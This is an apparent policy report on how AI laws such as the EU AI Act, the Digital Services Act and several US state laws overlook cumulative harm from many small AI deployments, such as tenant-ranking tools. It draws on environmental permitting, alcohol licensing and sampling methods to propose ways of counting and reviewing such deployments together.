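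The EU AI Act's incident reporting rules treat each event separately. A provider must report a serious incident, such as a death, lasting disruption to critical infrastructure or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. A thousand small errors do not add up to a serious incident if each is lawful. A "widespread infringement" has a shorter reporting deadline, but the Act defines this as a single act, or repeated conduct by the same company, that affects people in several countries. The same error by 400 companies would not qualify, so any reform of reporting would have to cover such cases.

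### The rules for general-purpose models

The Act also regulates base models, which it calls general-purpose AI models. Developers must document certain information about these models and share some of it with the companies that build on them, unless an exemption for open-source models applies. Developers of the most advanced models must also assess and reduce "systemic risks", report serious incidents and protect the models from theft and attack.

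Under the main threshold, the Commission presumes that a model poses systemic risks if its developer used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train it. The amount of computation used in training doesn't measure how many people depend on a model, so a small, cheap model could fall below the threshold and still run in thousands of offices.

The Act partly allows for this. The Commission can designate a model below the compute threshold, and one of the criteria is its reach. The Act presumes that a model has a high impact on the European market if at least 10,000 registered business users have access to it. Each of those users may use the model for something trivial, so this criterion takes the combined scale of small deployments into account.

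Counting a model's registered business users may understate how widely it is deployed. If five suppliers build letting tools on one model and sell them to 400 agencies, the developer may have only five registered business users. The agencies are the suppliers' customers, so the count could miss the organisations whose decisions affect tenants.

The Act also ties systemic risk to the capabilities of the most advanced models. The Commission's examples are help with chemical, biological or nuclear attacks, large cyberattacks, escape from human control and large-scale manipulation of beliefs. A tendency to underrate tenants with irregular incomes is a different sort of problem, and a much less capable model could have it. But the Act's definition of systemic risk also mentions harm to fundamental rights or to society that can spread through the supply chain, so a lawyer could argue that a shared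 bias counts. A developer with limited time will probably begin with the Commission's examples.

These duties also apply to one model at a time. Kim, Garg and colleagues found that models from different companies often give the same wrong answers, and no developer has to look for these shared errors.

### The letting agencies under the Act

How the law treats the 400 letting agencies depends on what their tools do. Renting a home from a private landlord is not one of the uses the Act lists. The nearest entry covers systems "intended to be used to evaluate the creditworthiness of natural persons", as quoted by the law firm DLA Piper (2026). The Act's introduction gives access to housing as one reason for including credit scores.

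A tool that ranks rental enquiries by moving date, household size and how well they match the advertisement is probably outside the high-risk list, but one that predicts whether someone will pay the rent may well be on it. In May 2026 the European Commission published its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* for consultation. According to *The Commission's new guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, a summary by the law firm ADVANT Nctm, the Commission takes a broad view of credit assessment. That makes it harder for a supplier to argue that predicting rent payment is not credit assessment.

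The Act places almost no duties on the agencies or their suppliers if the tool is outside the list. They must take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, a duty that the July amendment softened. They do not have to tell applicants about the tool, because it does not interact with them directly. The Act does not require anyone to register the tool, assess its effects on tenants or report its errors. The amendment allows providers and deployers of such systems to use sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, to look for bias where strictly necessary, but explicitly does not oblige them to do so.

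If the tool is on the list, then from December 2027 its supplier must test it, manage its risks, register it and monitor it, unless the exemption for older systems applies. The agencies must oversee it, tell applicants that they use it and assess its effects on fundamental rights. The supplier can't use the Article 6(3) exemption, because ranking people by their likelihood of paying is profiling.

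These duties would probably reduce errors. If better testing cut each tool's rate of wrongful rejection from 20% to 15%, the region would have 15,000 wrongful rejections a year instead of 20,000. But nobody would have to find out whether the remaining errors fall on the same people. Each supplier would report its own error rate, and each agency would describe its own lettings. If ten agencies wrongly rejected the same applicant, each agency's records would show a single ordinary mistake.

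The developers of the three base models would each have to document their model, unless the open-source exemption applies. Developers of models above the compute threshold would also have to assess systemic risks, though they may never consider tenant ranking in those assessments.

A worried national authority could investigate, but it would mainly check whether the suppliers and agencies had followed the Act, which requires very little of them if the tools are outside the list. Supervision is also divided. Under the July amendment, the AI Office supervises most systems whose provider also makes the base model, while national authorities supervise most of the others. So a national authority would oversee the letting tools, and the AI Office would oversee the models they are built on.

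### Online platforms and American state laws

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population, to assess the systemic risks of their services every year. These include effects on fundamental rights, elections and mental health. Because the threshold is based on users, it reflects the scale of a service better than training compute does. But it applies to each service separately, so ten video apps with five million users each could reach 50 million people without any of the apps having to make such an assessment.

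The Digital Services Act requires regulators to look at risks across services together, which most AI laws do not. A board of national regulators works with the Commission on a yearly report about the most prominent and recurrent risks across very large services, though the report does not cover smaller ones.

American states have concentrated on the companies that build the most powerful models. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million have heavier duties, including publishing how they manage catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a *single incident*. A thousand separate incidents that each injured one person would fall outside the definition, even if they clearly shared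 a cause.

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 both take effect at the start of 2027 and also concentrate on large developers. New York uses the same revenue figure and requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028. These laws are meant to prevent disasters, so it would be unfair to criticise them for ignoring letting agencies. They become a problem for small deployments only if people assume that a state with an AI safety law has dealt with AI in general.

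Colorado's legislation comes closest to the letting example. Its 2024 law covered "consequential decisions" about housing, jobs, loans and other important matters, and excused many deployers with fewer than 50 employees from some of its main duties. In 2026 the legislature replaced it with a narrower law that starts in January 2027. The new law still covers housing, but relies mainly on telling people about automated systems and letting them challenge decisions that go against them. That could help a tenant who knows that an agency has turned her down, but it will help less if nobody phones her and she assumes that someone else asked first. Someone rejected by ten agencies could in principle bring ten challenges, but the law doesn't require anyone to put the ten decisions together.

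| Rule | Unit that triggers the main duties | What can build up below it |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | One system with a listed purpose | Unlisted uses, exempt helper tools and further copies of older systems |
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | One model above 10²⁵ operations, or one that the Commission designates | Smaller models in wide use, and errors that several models share |
| Digital Services Act | One service with 45 million monthly users in the EU | Similar effects from many smaller services |
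| California's SB 53 | One developer of a model above 10²⁶ operations, with more duties above $500 million in revenue | Harm spread over many incidents, and harm from smaller developers |
| New York's RAISE Act | One large developer, with revenue above $500 million | Harm from smaller developers and from ordinary deployments |
| Illinois's SB 315 | One large developer | Harm from smaller developers and from ordinary deployments |
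| Colorado's AI law | One important decision about one person | Repeated rejections by different organisations |

### What American federal documents cover

The United States has no federal law comparable to the EU's Act, but its government has produced many documents about AI. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) examines 684 of them from January 2020 to January 2026, including laws, bills and executive orders. The researchers used a language model to record which of 24 risks each document mentioned and whether it described specific measures in any detail.

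Nearly half of the documents, 332, mentioned security weaknesses and attacks. Nine mentioned risks from several AI systems interacting, and only one of those gave any detail. Sixteen mentioned the economic and cultural devaluation of human effort, none in depth. The sector that includes property rental appeared in 48 documents, eight of which described in detail how to govern AI there.

Hung and colleagues observe that coverage tends to be thinnest where harms are complex, indirect or cumulative, or where nobody is clearly responsible. This is their interpretation, since cumulative harm was not one of the 24 risks they measured. The closest category, the interaction of several systems, leaves out harms that simply add up and repeated effects on the same person.

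The counts also mix enacted laws with proposals that may never pass, and they leave out general laws that apply to AI without mentioning it. For instance, a landlord who uses a biased AI tool may break the federal fair housing law. The figures are therefore better evidence of what federal officials and lawmakers have written about AI than of what the law allows.

### Do other rules already fill the gaps?

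One reply is that rules for base models already deal with the most important cause of correlated failure. Three developers could improve all 400 letting tools at once by correcting a fault in their models, which is far cheaper than 400 inspections. This is a good reason to regulate models, though doing so works best for faults that a developer can find without knowing how customers will use the model.

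Other faults appear only after developers adapt a shared model. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues found that how much systems' failures overlapped depended partly on these adaptations, which the model's original developer may never see. Duties on the makers of general-purpose models would also not have applied to pymetrics, which screened job applicants with models it trained itself.

A second reply is that general laws cover small systems too. European law bans racial discrimination in access to housing, however small the landlord or agency. Consumer law forbids businesses of any size from misleading their customers. The General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions with serious effects on people that software makes without human involvement. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's highest court held that producing a credit score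 can itself be such a decision if a lender relies on it heavily. A tenant could make a similar argument about a ranking if staff never phone anyone near the bottom.

These laws close much of the gap left by omission, so unlisted AI is still regulated. They do less about isolated decisions. A tenant with an irregular income has no claim for discrimination if the tools simply misjudge irregular incomes. Even with a good claim, she has to identify each agency, find out that it used a tool and show what the tool did to her. Data protection law allows one assessment to cover a set of similar uses with similar high risks, so 400 agencies could study their tools together, but it doesn't require them to.

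Some legal critics make the opposite complaint, that the AI Act over-regulates. A tool that finds duplicate records or improves the wording of a text can end up on the high-risk list merely because someone uses it in a sensitive field. Its provider must then prove and document that it deserves an exemption. The critics add that lawmakers drew up the list with little evidence of actual harm, and that the Act gives too little weight to benefits. Benefits matter in letting too, because the tools may still make fewer errors than the staff they replace.

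The critics are probably right about some individual tools, and they have a strong argument against adding every small system to the list. But that doesn't mean the tools are harmless together. Lawmakers who sort systems into tiers in advance can easily overburden a harmless tool in a sensitive field with paperwork while missing the combined effect of many tools in a field that seems less sensitive. A regulator could reduce the duties on individual tools and still study their combined effect.

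### Which environmental failures recur

AI laws assess systems in isolation, in almost the same way. Providers and deployers of high-risk systems have to examine their own systems closely, but nobody has to assess the overall state of what those systems all affect, such as fair access to housing. Nor is there a baseline for measuring how it changes. A provider will compare its tool's performance with its own specifications, which doesn't show whether tenants find it harder to rent a home than they did five years ago.

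The Article 6(3) exemption is weaker in one respect than the American exclusions of 1978, because it doesn't require providers to consider cumulative effects. American agencies often ignored this requirement, so leaving it out may matter less in practice than it seems. But because the American rules included it, opponents could at least challenge the agencies in court.

Lawmakers have partly avoided some other failures. A list of purposes is harder to evade by splitting up a product than a size threshold is, although a supplier might still divide one product into several "preparatory" tools. The public register will make some exempt systems visible. The rules for base models apply at the source that many systems share. Article 7 lets the Commission judge a whole category of use, but it has yet to show whether it will use that power for systems whose individual risks are small.

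Environmental assessors could make a project's effects look trivial by choosing a very wide study area. This problem transfers poorly to AI because deployments that share a model or affect the same people have no natural boundary on a map. A regulator has to choose which people and systems to count together, and that choice could also hide the total effect.

The other is that the owner of the hundredth cabin on the lake could do almost nothing about the 99 before hers. AI developers can often change a model for all their customers at once, so existing sources of harm need not be permanent. The exemption for older systems removes some of this advantage, because providers avoid new duties as long as they don't change a design.

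AI is also harder to govern because most organisations can start using an AI tool without asking permission or telling anyone. Each cabin owner had to ask for permission, so the official at least knew how many cabins there were.

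## Finding and counting the small deployments

Small AI deployments have no permit files like those for the cabins on the lake, so somebody has to find them before a regulator can judge their combined effects.

### What a regulator needs to know

To work out the combined effect of the tools that letting agencies use to rank applicants, a regulator needs to know how many agencies use them, which base models they run on, which applicants they rank and how often they rank people wrongly. The number of tools and their error rate give a simple total of errors. The base models suggest where errors may coincide, and information about applicants shows whether the same people keep losing out. The regulator must also monitor the valued component itself, for instance by measuring how long people with irregular incomes take to find a home.

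Laws rarely require anyone to collect all of this. Nelson (2025), in *Information*, argues that rules against cumulative harm should produce the necessary data rather than rely on what already exists. She points out that rules seldom require data on activities that the law leaves unregulated, although these can also do serious harm together. One exception is Australia's Murray-Darling Basin, where state water plans must provide for monitoring unregulated uses, such as tree plantations and household water supplies, and for assessing whether they could together reduce the water in rivers and aquifers. Similarly, a government can count letting tools outside the high-risk list without regulating them.

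### What pollution inventories show

The United States has run its Toxics Release Inventory since the 1980s. Factories and some other sites report to it each year how much of each listed chemical they release. In general, a site reports a chemical only if it has the equivalent of at least ten full-time employees and makes or processes more than 25,000 pounds of the chemical a year, or uses more than 10,000 pounds in some other way. Like other thresholds, these leave the combined releases of many smaller sites uncounted.

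The Environmental Protection Agency, which runs the inventory, later set much lower cut-offs for chemicals that persist and build up in living things. The cut-off for mercury is 10 pounds. Reporting therefore depends on both how much of a substance a site handles and how the substance accumulates.

For the smallest sources of air pollution, the agency mostly relies on estimates. It multiplies a measure of activity, such as the amount of wood people burn, by the average pollution per unit of activity, so it doesn't need a form from every household with a wood stove. A housing regulator could estimate the yearly total of wrongful rejections in the same way, without requiring any agency to report. But the regulator would need a sound figure for the average tool's error rate, and the total wouldn't show whether the errors fall on the same people.

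Reports from polluters also need checking. In 2006 Scott de Marchi and James Hamilton compared the inventory with readings from government air monitors. They found that large falls in reported emissions did not always match the falls in measured pollution. Brazil avoids relying on self-reports in the Amazon by using satellites to detect forest clearance. Nelson cites research suggesting that the satellites improved enforcement and reduced deforestation. No one has a comparable view of AI, though the developers of base models come closest because they can see the traffic to their own models.

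### Government registers

Most public registers of AI cover only what governments use themselves. The EU database will also cover companies, but it can't provide a useful count until the high-risk rules begin, and even then it will leave out uses that aren't on the high-risk list.

The Dutch government's Algorithm Register is one of the largest. Its *Dashboard* (2026) showed 1,450 descriptions in June 2026, when 513 organisations had joined. The Dutch Ministry of the Interior and Kingdom Relations' *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (2025), a letter to parliament, gave a count of 675 at the start of 2025. The minister decided against a legal duty to register for now, but asked government auditors to check the quality and completeness of the entries. Coverage is uneven. Amsterdam had published 69 descriptions by June 2026, while Maastricht had joined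 but published none.

An entry in the register isn't always one AI deployment. According to a document of the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, the Dutch tax authority had 84 algorithms important enough to publish. It had dealt with 39 of them, grouping some together, and had published 35 entries. But if twenty towns buy the same product and each registers it, that product has twenty entries. Some entries describe things most people wouldn't call AI, such as a decision tree that helps health inspectors choose which new care providers to look at first.

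Asking organisations what AI they use can reveal far more systems than a register does. The Netherlands Court of Audit's *Focus on AI in central government* (2024) surveyed 70 government bodies, which reported 433 AI systems that they were using or had used. Only 5% of these were in the register. Many of the rest were still experiments, and the register has more than doubled since, so the gap is probably smaller now. The auditors also found that organisations had an incentive to classify their systems as low risk. A count that depends on organisations' own risk ratings will tend to miss the systems rated lowest, which are the ones that matter for cumulative harm.

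The British register is smaller because its scope is narrower. It had 59 records in May 2025, according to Data in Government's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025), and 125 when officials described it in *Designing transparency for government AI*. It covers tools that significantly influence decisions or deal with the public, according to a minister's answer in Parallel Parliament's *Government Departments* (2026). A tool that sorts a department's letters might not be covered.

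The United States has the longest list. Its federal agencies reported 3,611 uses of AI for 2025, including 1,818 they had deployed or piloted, according to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026). That article puts the increase over 2024 at 105%, while Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) puts it at 69%. They start from different totals for 2024, 1,757 and about 2,133 respectively, as ExecutiveGov's *Federal AI Use Cases Surge Past 3,600 as Agencies Scale Adoption* (2026) reports. NASA alone went from about 18 uses to 425, according to FedScoop. That is more than a quarter of the government's increase, measured from the higher 2024 total. Brookings attributes some of the growth to clearer reporting instructions and some to real expansion. A regulator tracking a total over time therefore has to keep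 the counting rules fixed, or at least recount earlier years under the new ones.

The American rules also let agencies report common small uses collectively. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025), from the White House budget office, lists 20 everyday uses, such as sorting emails, drafting documents and summarising long reports, that an agency can record once each, however many of its offices do them. OMB says reporting every instance would be impracticable, which is surely right, but the inventory then doesn't show how many offices use AI for each task.

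Individual entries are also incomplete. OMB's form has a field for the vendor's name but none for the base model, the number of people affected or the error rate. Agencies must give more detail about "high-impact" uses, yet Brookings found that over 85% of those in operation lacked some of the required information about reducing risks. It also found that agencies had moved 32 uses out of the higher-risk group since the year before. For more than half of these, the agency's reason was that the AI's output was not the "principal basis" for a decision.

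### Incident reports

Incident reports could reveal harm from systems that no register lists. The best-known public collection is the AI Incident Database, which volunteers and researchers build largely from news coverage. Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz selected 480 of the database's 1,365 records for *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (2026). Organisations had discovered 24 of these incidents (5%) through their own monitoring. Journalists, users, researchers, regulators or courts had revealed the rest.

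Mumtaz and colleagues conclude that 77% of the incidents lacked the monitoring that the EU's AI Act requires. This is weak evidence, because they searched public reports for keywords and applied duties that have not yet taken effect. The 95% figure also needs care, since a company that quietly finds and fixes a fault may never appear in the database. But it shows that cases get in when somebody outside the organisation notices them. A tenant whom nobody phones has little to notice and no story to give a journalist. We can therefore infer very little about the number of small harms from the number of recorded incidents.

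Official reporting might do better, but *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* (Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz, January 2026) argues that the European Commission's draft guidelines on serious incidents assume one system, one event and one cause. It proposes that reports cover harm from several interacting systems and from repeated events, and that users, researchers and whistleblowers have a confidential way to report. One of its examples is the "flash crash" of 2010, when automated traders drove American share prices down within minutes, but regulators could hardly have missed that. Its example of German petrol stations is stronger, because prices rose even though no station had an incident to report.

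The duty to report now takes effect later, along with the other high-risk rules. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the July amendment to the Act, also requires providers to report to the AI Office if it supervises their systems, and to national authorities otherwise. The AI Office must pass the reports it receives on to the authority in the provider's country. Even so, reports about products that run on the same model may reach several authorities, and someone will have to compare those reports.

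European law already requires makers of medical devices to report a statistically significant rise in the frequency or severity of certain incidents that are not serious individually. This "trend reporting" catches a device that is getting worse, but not a high error rate that stays constant or a fault that several manufacturers share. A similar rule for small AI errors would need to cover those cases too.

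| Item | Report on one serious event | Report on many small or linked events |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A death, a major disruption or a breach of rights | More than a set number or rate of errors in a period, or the same fault at several organisations |
| Systems | The provider's own system | Each product and version, its base model, and other systems it responds to |
| Scale | What happened in this case | The number of errors and the number of decisions, which together give a rate |
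| People | Who suffered harm | How many people, from which groups, and how many of them more than once |
| Cause | The fault in the system | Evidence for and against a common cause |
| Correction | What the provider changed | Which customers have received the change |

Suppliers are better placed than agencies to write such reports. Suppose that five suppliers each serve 80 of the 400 letting agencies, and that each agency wrongly rejects 50 applicants a year. Each supplier's products then cause 4,000 wrongful rejections a year. But neither agencies nor suppliers can identify these errors, because nobody finds out whether a rejected applicant would have paid the rent on time. Reports work for failures that somebody can recognise, and a regulator has to test for the rest.

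### Usage data and surveys of banks

Model developers publish some figures on how people use their products. For *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), researchers at OpenAI and outside economists used software to sort a large sample of messages by purpose, without reading the messages themselves. The study covered personal accounts but not business ones. Anthropic's Economic Index includes companies that connect their own software to Anthropic's models. In September 2025, it reported that in 77% of this business use, the customer handed over a task rather than working through it with the model.

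Usage data published by AI developers are good for spotting a new kind of use early, but they describe tasks, not deployments. For example, a developer that sees traffic from a company supplying tools to letting agencies may not know that 80 agencies use them. It also doesn't see what happens to the rental applicants. Each developer chooses its own categories and what to publish, so nobody can simply add up the figures from different developers.

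Financial authorities have come closer to asking the right questions because they have long worried about many banks depending on one supplier. In 2024 the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority published a survey of nearly 120 British financial firms. Three-quarters were already using AI. A third of all AI uses came from outside suppliers, up from 17% in 2022. The three most common model suppliers accounted for 44% of all the model suppliers firms named.

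That last figure is only a rough indication of the risk of correlated failure. It is based on how often firms name a supplier, so a bank's holiday-booking assistant counts as much as the system it uses for loan decisions. Two suppliers may also sell the same base model under different names. Nearly half the firms said they only partly understood the AI they used, so some of them probably couldn't have told the authorities what it was built on. Banks are used to answering their regulators' questions, whereas most letting agencies have no comparable supervisor.

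### Testing a random sample

A regulator doesn't need a complete list of deployments to estimate how many are faulty. Suppose it picks 300 at random, tests them thoroughly and finds no serious fault. If a share p of all deployments had one, the chance of this result would be

(1 − p)³⁰⁰.

If the true share is 1%, the chance of a clean result is about 4.9%. A higher share would make a clean result even less likely, so the regulator can say with 95% confidence that the true share is below about 1%. For other sample sizes, the 95% limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of clean tests, which gives 5% after 60 clean tests and 0.1% after 3,000.

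The size of the population hardly matters unless the sample is a large part of it. The same 300 tests would be enough for 20,000 deployments or two million. This makes sampling far cheaper than registration, and fairer to small firms, since nearly all of them would never hear from the regulator. Sampling could also show that a class of tools is harmless enough to leave alone.

The result depends on the selection and the test. If suppliers choose which customers the regulator visits, the calculation is invalid. If a third of the chosen agencies refuse, they may be the ones hiding problems. If the test detects only half of all faults, the limit doubles to 2%. Where there is no AI register to sample from, the regulator could use an ordinary list of businesses and ask each one it picks whether it uses such a tool.

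Even if at most 1% of deployments are faulty, that could be 200 out of 20,000. Sampling is also a poor way to look for rare disasters, since ruling out a fault rate above 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 tests with no faults found.

### Finding correlated failure

To detect correlated failure, inspectors have to give every tool the same test cases, because separate error rates can't reveal it, however large the sample. Suppose that ten tools each reject 200 of the same 1,000 suitable applicants. If the tools err independently, almost certainly no applicant will be rejected by all ten. If the tools always agree, 200 will. In the intermediate case described earlier, where the ten act as one on a random tenth of applicants, about 20 will. So even a weak correlation would show up without more tests. The inspectors should keep the test cases secret and replace them regularly, or suppliers will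 adjust their tools to pass.

The results of shared tests apply only to the versions inspectors tried, and one update to a base model can change hundreds of tools at once. The tests also don't show how tools interact, because a tool in a test isn't responding to its competitors. Tests with invented applicants can't show how often a real person encounters the same model.

A regulator could sample people as well as tools. It might ask several hundred randomly chosen home-seekers to record where they applied and who replied. If far more of them heard nothing from anyone than chance would explain, something would be wrong, though the records wouldn't show whether AI was to blame. The two kinds of sample work best together, because the regulator can find a pattern in people's records and then use the sample of tools to trace it to its source.

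### Who pays, and who reads the results

Reporting is hardest for small organisations. The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, observes that smaller organisations are often less open about AI because they have little spare capacity. So it makes sense to ask five suppliers for lists of customers and base models before asking 400 agencies to fill in forms.

Environmental laws offer several ways to divide the cost of monitoring and to choose where to begin. Nelson explains that water companies in Melbourne charge businesses for their waste water partly according to how much monitoring it needs. Canada splits the cost of recording fish catches between government and fishers. California's law gives priority in groundwater monitoring to certain places, including those that depend heavily on groundwater. An AI regulator could likewise start by monitoring a few services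 that people can't easily do without, such as housing and bank accounts.

A regulator can collect suppliers' customer lists and their contracts with model developers in confidence and publish only totals, as statistics offices do with company accounts. Suppliers will object that this information is a trade secret. The British government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard guidance for public sector bodies* lets organisations withhold details that would damage commercial interests, hinder law enforcement or help people to game a system, and these are good reasons not to publish everything.

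Linking all the agencies' records by name could identify people whom every agency rejects, but it would also create a list of everyone who had trouble renting a home, which landlords might want to see. Testing the agencies with invented applicants, or asking volunteers to keep their own records, avoids most of this risk to privacy and is usually enough to show whether a problem exists.

It is also unclear whether anybody looks at the results. Dutch citizens who want to check an algorithm have to go to the register and search for it, an obstacle that Computer Weekly reported in an early article on the scheme. *Working in the open*, from Britain's Government Digital Service, describes a March 2026 evaluation of how well the British records increase public understanding and trust, but does not report its findings. Nelson warns that information may change little unless someone presses for action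 on it.

Even if few people read a register, inspectors can use it to draw a sample of deployments. For that purpose, a short entry for every deployment, giving the product, supplier, base model and use, is more useful than a detailed description of one in twenty.

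## Reviewing small activities as a class

Once officials can find and count small activities, they can review them together. Several governments have procedures for this that set no numerical limit on the total. The procedures differ mainly in who works out the combined effect and what that person can do about it.

### One permit for thousands of projects

In the United States, anyone who wants to put soil, rock or other fill into a river or wetland generally needs permission from the Army Corps of Engineers. For a large project, the Corps studies the site and issues an individual permit. For small, common projects, section 404(e) of the Clean Water Act lets it issue a class permit, which authorises a whole category of activities under common conditions. The activities must be similar in nature and do only minimal harm, both individually and cumulatively. A class permit lasts at most five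 years.

The U.S. Army Corps of Engineers has issued nationwide permits of this kind since 1977. Its *Reissuance and Modification of Nationwide Permits* (2026) contains the current 57, which run from March 2026 to March 2031 and cover activities such as mooring buoys, boat ramps, cranberry growing and housing. The procedure has five steps.

1. Headquarters estimates how often people will use each permit over five years and how much water and wetland they will affect. It publishes a proposal, takes comments and decides whether the national total is minimal.
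2. Regional engineers ask the same question about each state or district. They can add conditions, or suspend or revoke a permit there.
3. A builder checks that a project fits the category and meets the conditions. Under some permits, work can then start without any notice to the Corps. Under others, the builder must notify the district office, which can add conditions or insist on an individual permit. If the office doesn't reply within 45 days, work can usually begin.
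4. District engineers monitor how much use each permit gets in their area, and can restrict it if they think the combined harm may become more than minimal.
5. Before the permit expires, the Corps renews it, changes it or lets it lapse.

The Corps does the cumulative analysis itself, so the owner of a boat ramp doesn't have to pay for a study of the whole river. Owners pay to meet the conditions, which can include restoring wetland elsewhere to replace what they fill.

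The clearest measured result is speed. In the 2024 fiscal year, the Corps took an average of 55 days to process a notification under a class permit and 253 days to process a standard individual permit. The Corps argues that this difference encourages builders to shrink their projects until they qualify for a class permit. Some probably do, but the two averages can't show how many, since projects that need individual permits are also likely to be harder to assess.

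In the 2026 round, the Corps renewed 56 of its 57 existing permits, dropped one for fish farms and added one for work that helps fish get past obstacles. It had proposed no changes to 43 of them. Many commenters wanted to raise the half-acre limit on losses in many of the permits, and many suggested three acres. Others wanted the Corps to require notice of every use. It refused both requests, pointing out that the Act does not require it to track every activity.

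### The dispute over pipelines

Nationwide Permit 12, which covers oil and gas pipelines, tests the limits of this method. In *Complaint* (2026), filed in July, Alabama Rivers Alliance and four other conservation groups ask a federal court to strike down the permit. They cite the Corps' estimates that builders will use it about 18,500 times in five years and affect about 7,500 acres. That averages 0.4 acres per use, 15 times the Corps' figure for a boat ramp.

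The groups object to how the Corps counts projects. Under most class permits, everything that one owner proposes counts as one project. Under the pipeline permit, however, each separate crossing of a river or wetland counts as a project, with its own limit of half an acre of permanent loss. According to the groups, the developer of one planned pipeline intends to use the permit for more than 1,300 crossings, six of them over the same creek within a tenth of a mile.

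The unit of the limit matters too. A half-acre limit covers 2,178 feet of a stream ten feet wide. Ten other class permits also had a limit of 300 feet of stream bed until the Corps removed it in 2021.

The groups also say that the Corps found the effect of pipelines minor partly by comparing it with the effects of all other human activities on American waters. Wide study areas make a single project look trivial in a similar way. The groups add that the Corps expects more than a thousand uses of the permit to go unreported each year, so it will not be able to check its forecast against what happened.

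These are one side's claims. Waterkeeper Alliance's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) argues similarly, and Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Alabama Rivers Alliance v. United States Army Corps of Engineers* (2026) lists the first suit as ongoing. The Corps relies on the limit for each crossing, regional conditions and its power to require an individual permit. It also says it must interpret "similar in nature" broadly to make class permits practical.

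Even so, three levels of review may leave a gap if each level relies on another. Headquarters doesn't know where the crossings will be, so it depends on the districts to catch local harm. District engineers don't have to repeat the national analysis. They need only record a "brief statement" that the effects in their area are minimal.

The same difficulty arises with endangered species. In 2020 a federal court ruled that the Corps must consult wildlife agencies about the permit programme, according to the campaign group Friends of the Earth. The Corps maintains that the permits themselves affect no protected species, because any use that might affect one needs its own consultation. A consultation on each use could protect a rare mussel from one crossing, but somebody still has to consider the combined effect of fifty crossings of the mussel's river. Some districts have arranged regional consultations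 that could do this.

A faster route also attracts pressure to widen it. NRDC objects in *Army Corps Reissues Fast‑Track Permits That Endanger Streams and Wetlands* that the 2026 round opened a shortcut for data centres. The system depends on an agency willing to regulate. A senior army official said in March 2026 that the Corps was "getting out of the business of regulating wetlands", although it was still issuing permits the following week, according to Bloomberg Law's *Army Corps Wetlands Permitting Continues After Promise to Quit* (2026).

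### Refusing one more bar

In England, a council can refuse a licence for a new bar because of the bars already nearby. Normally it must grant a licence if nobody raises a relevant objection, and the police may have little reason to object to one well-run bar. But a street with forty such bars may still have fights and noise at closing time.

A council that thinks an area has reached this point collects evidence such as police and ambulance records, consults local people and businesses, and publishes a cumulative impact policy for the area. It must reconsider the policy at least every three years. If someone objects to an application for a new licence in the area, the council will normally refuse it unless the applicant can show that the new premises won't add to the problem. The policy can cover shops that sell alcohol as well as bars, as NIHR's *Licensing decisions by local authorities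 can reduce alcohol related hospital admissions* explains.

The council pays for the evidence about the area, and the applicant pays only to argue for an exception. Publishing the policy beforehand helps with the problem of the hundredth cabin on the lake, because an official can then use it to refuse the latest applicant. Existing bars keep their licences, though, so the policy can slow growth but can't reduce the number of bars. The council must also grant any application that nobody objects to.

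Researchers have measured what happened to people in cumulative impact areas, which is rare for aggregate review. One study, summarised by NIHR, a British public funder of health research, compared councils by how actively they used these areas and refused applications. In the most active places, alcohol-related hospital admissions in 2015 were about 5% lower than the researchers would have expected without an active policy.

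NIHR's *Stricter alcohol licensing policies were linked to declines in crime rates* summarises a companion study on crime. Violent crimes, sexual crimes and public order offences fell by about 4% to 6% more in places with the most active policies than in places without them, but only until 2013. The researchers also tracked financial fraud, which has no direct connection with drinking. If fraud had followed the same pattern, something other than licensing would have been a more likely explanation.

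Councils that choose to adopt these licensing policies may also be taking other steps to address drinking. To account for this, de Vocht, Tilling and Pliakas (2017), in *The intervention effect of local alcohol licensing policies on hospital admission*, compared admissions in areas that introduced new policies with an estimate, based on data from other areas, of what admissions would have been without them. They estimated that the policies reduced admissions by about 6%, but their range of uncertainty just included no effect. They also described the earlier evidence of a health benefit as weak.

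Together, the studies suggest a modest benefit. They can't show how much of it came from treating bars as a group, because the most active councils also refused more applications in general.

### Polluted neighbourhoods and polluters of any size

New Jersey applies a stronger presumption to certain polluting facilities, such as incinerators and landfills. Under its environmental justice law, the state first identifies "overburdened" communities, mainly by income, ethnicity and command of English, and compares the environmental and health pressures on them with those elsewhere. A company that wants to build one of these facilities in such a community has to pay for a study of the combined pressures and hold a public hearing.

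If a new facility would add to disproportionate pressures, the state must refuse it unless it serves an essential environmental, health or safety need of the community itself. A plant that treated the neighbourhood's own sewage might qualify, but Nelson notes that economic benefit doesn't count, so jobs alone wouldn't be enough. When an existing facility needs its permit renewed, the state can impose conditions but can't refuse on these grounds. The law covers only listed types of facility, so a hundred small workshops of other types could add to the neighbourhood's pollution without triggering it.

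The law in the Australian state of Victoria covers those workshops. It requires anyone whose activity may create a risk of harm from pollution or waste to minimise that risk "so far as reasonably practicable". The duty has no size threshold, and lawmakers drafted it partly to deal with the cumulative effects of small polluters. Each business pays for its own precautions, and a car wash may not have to take every precaution that is practicable for a refinery.

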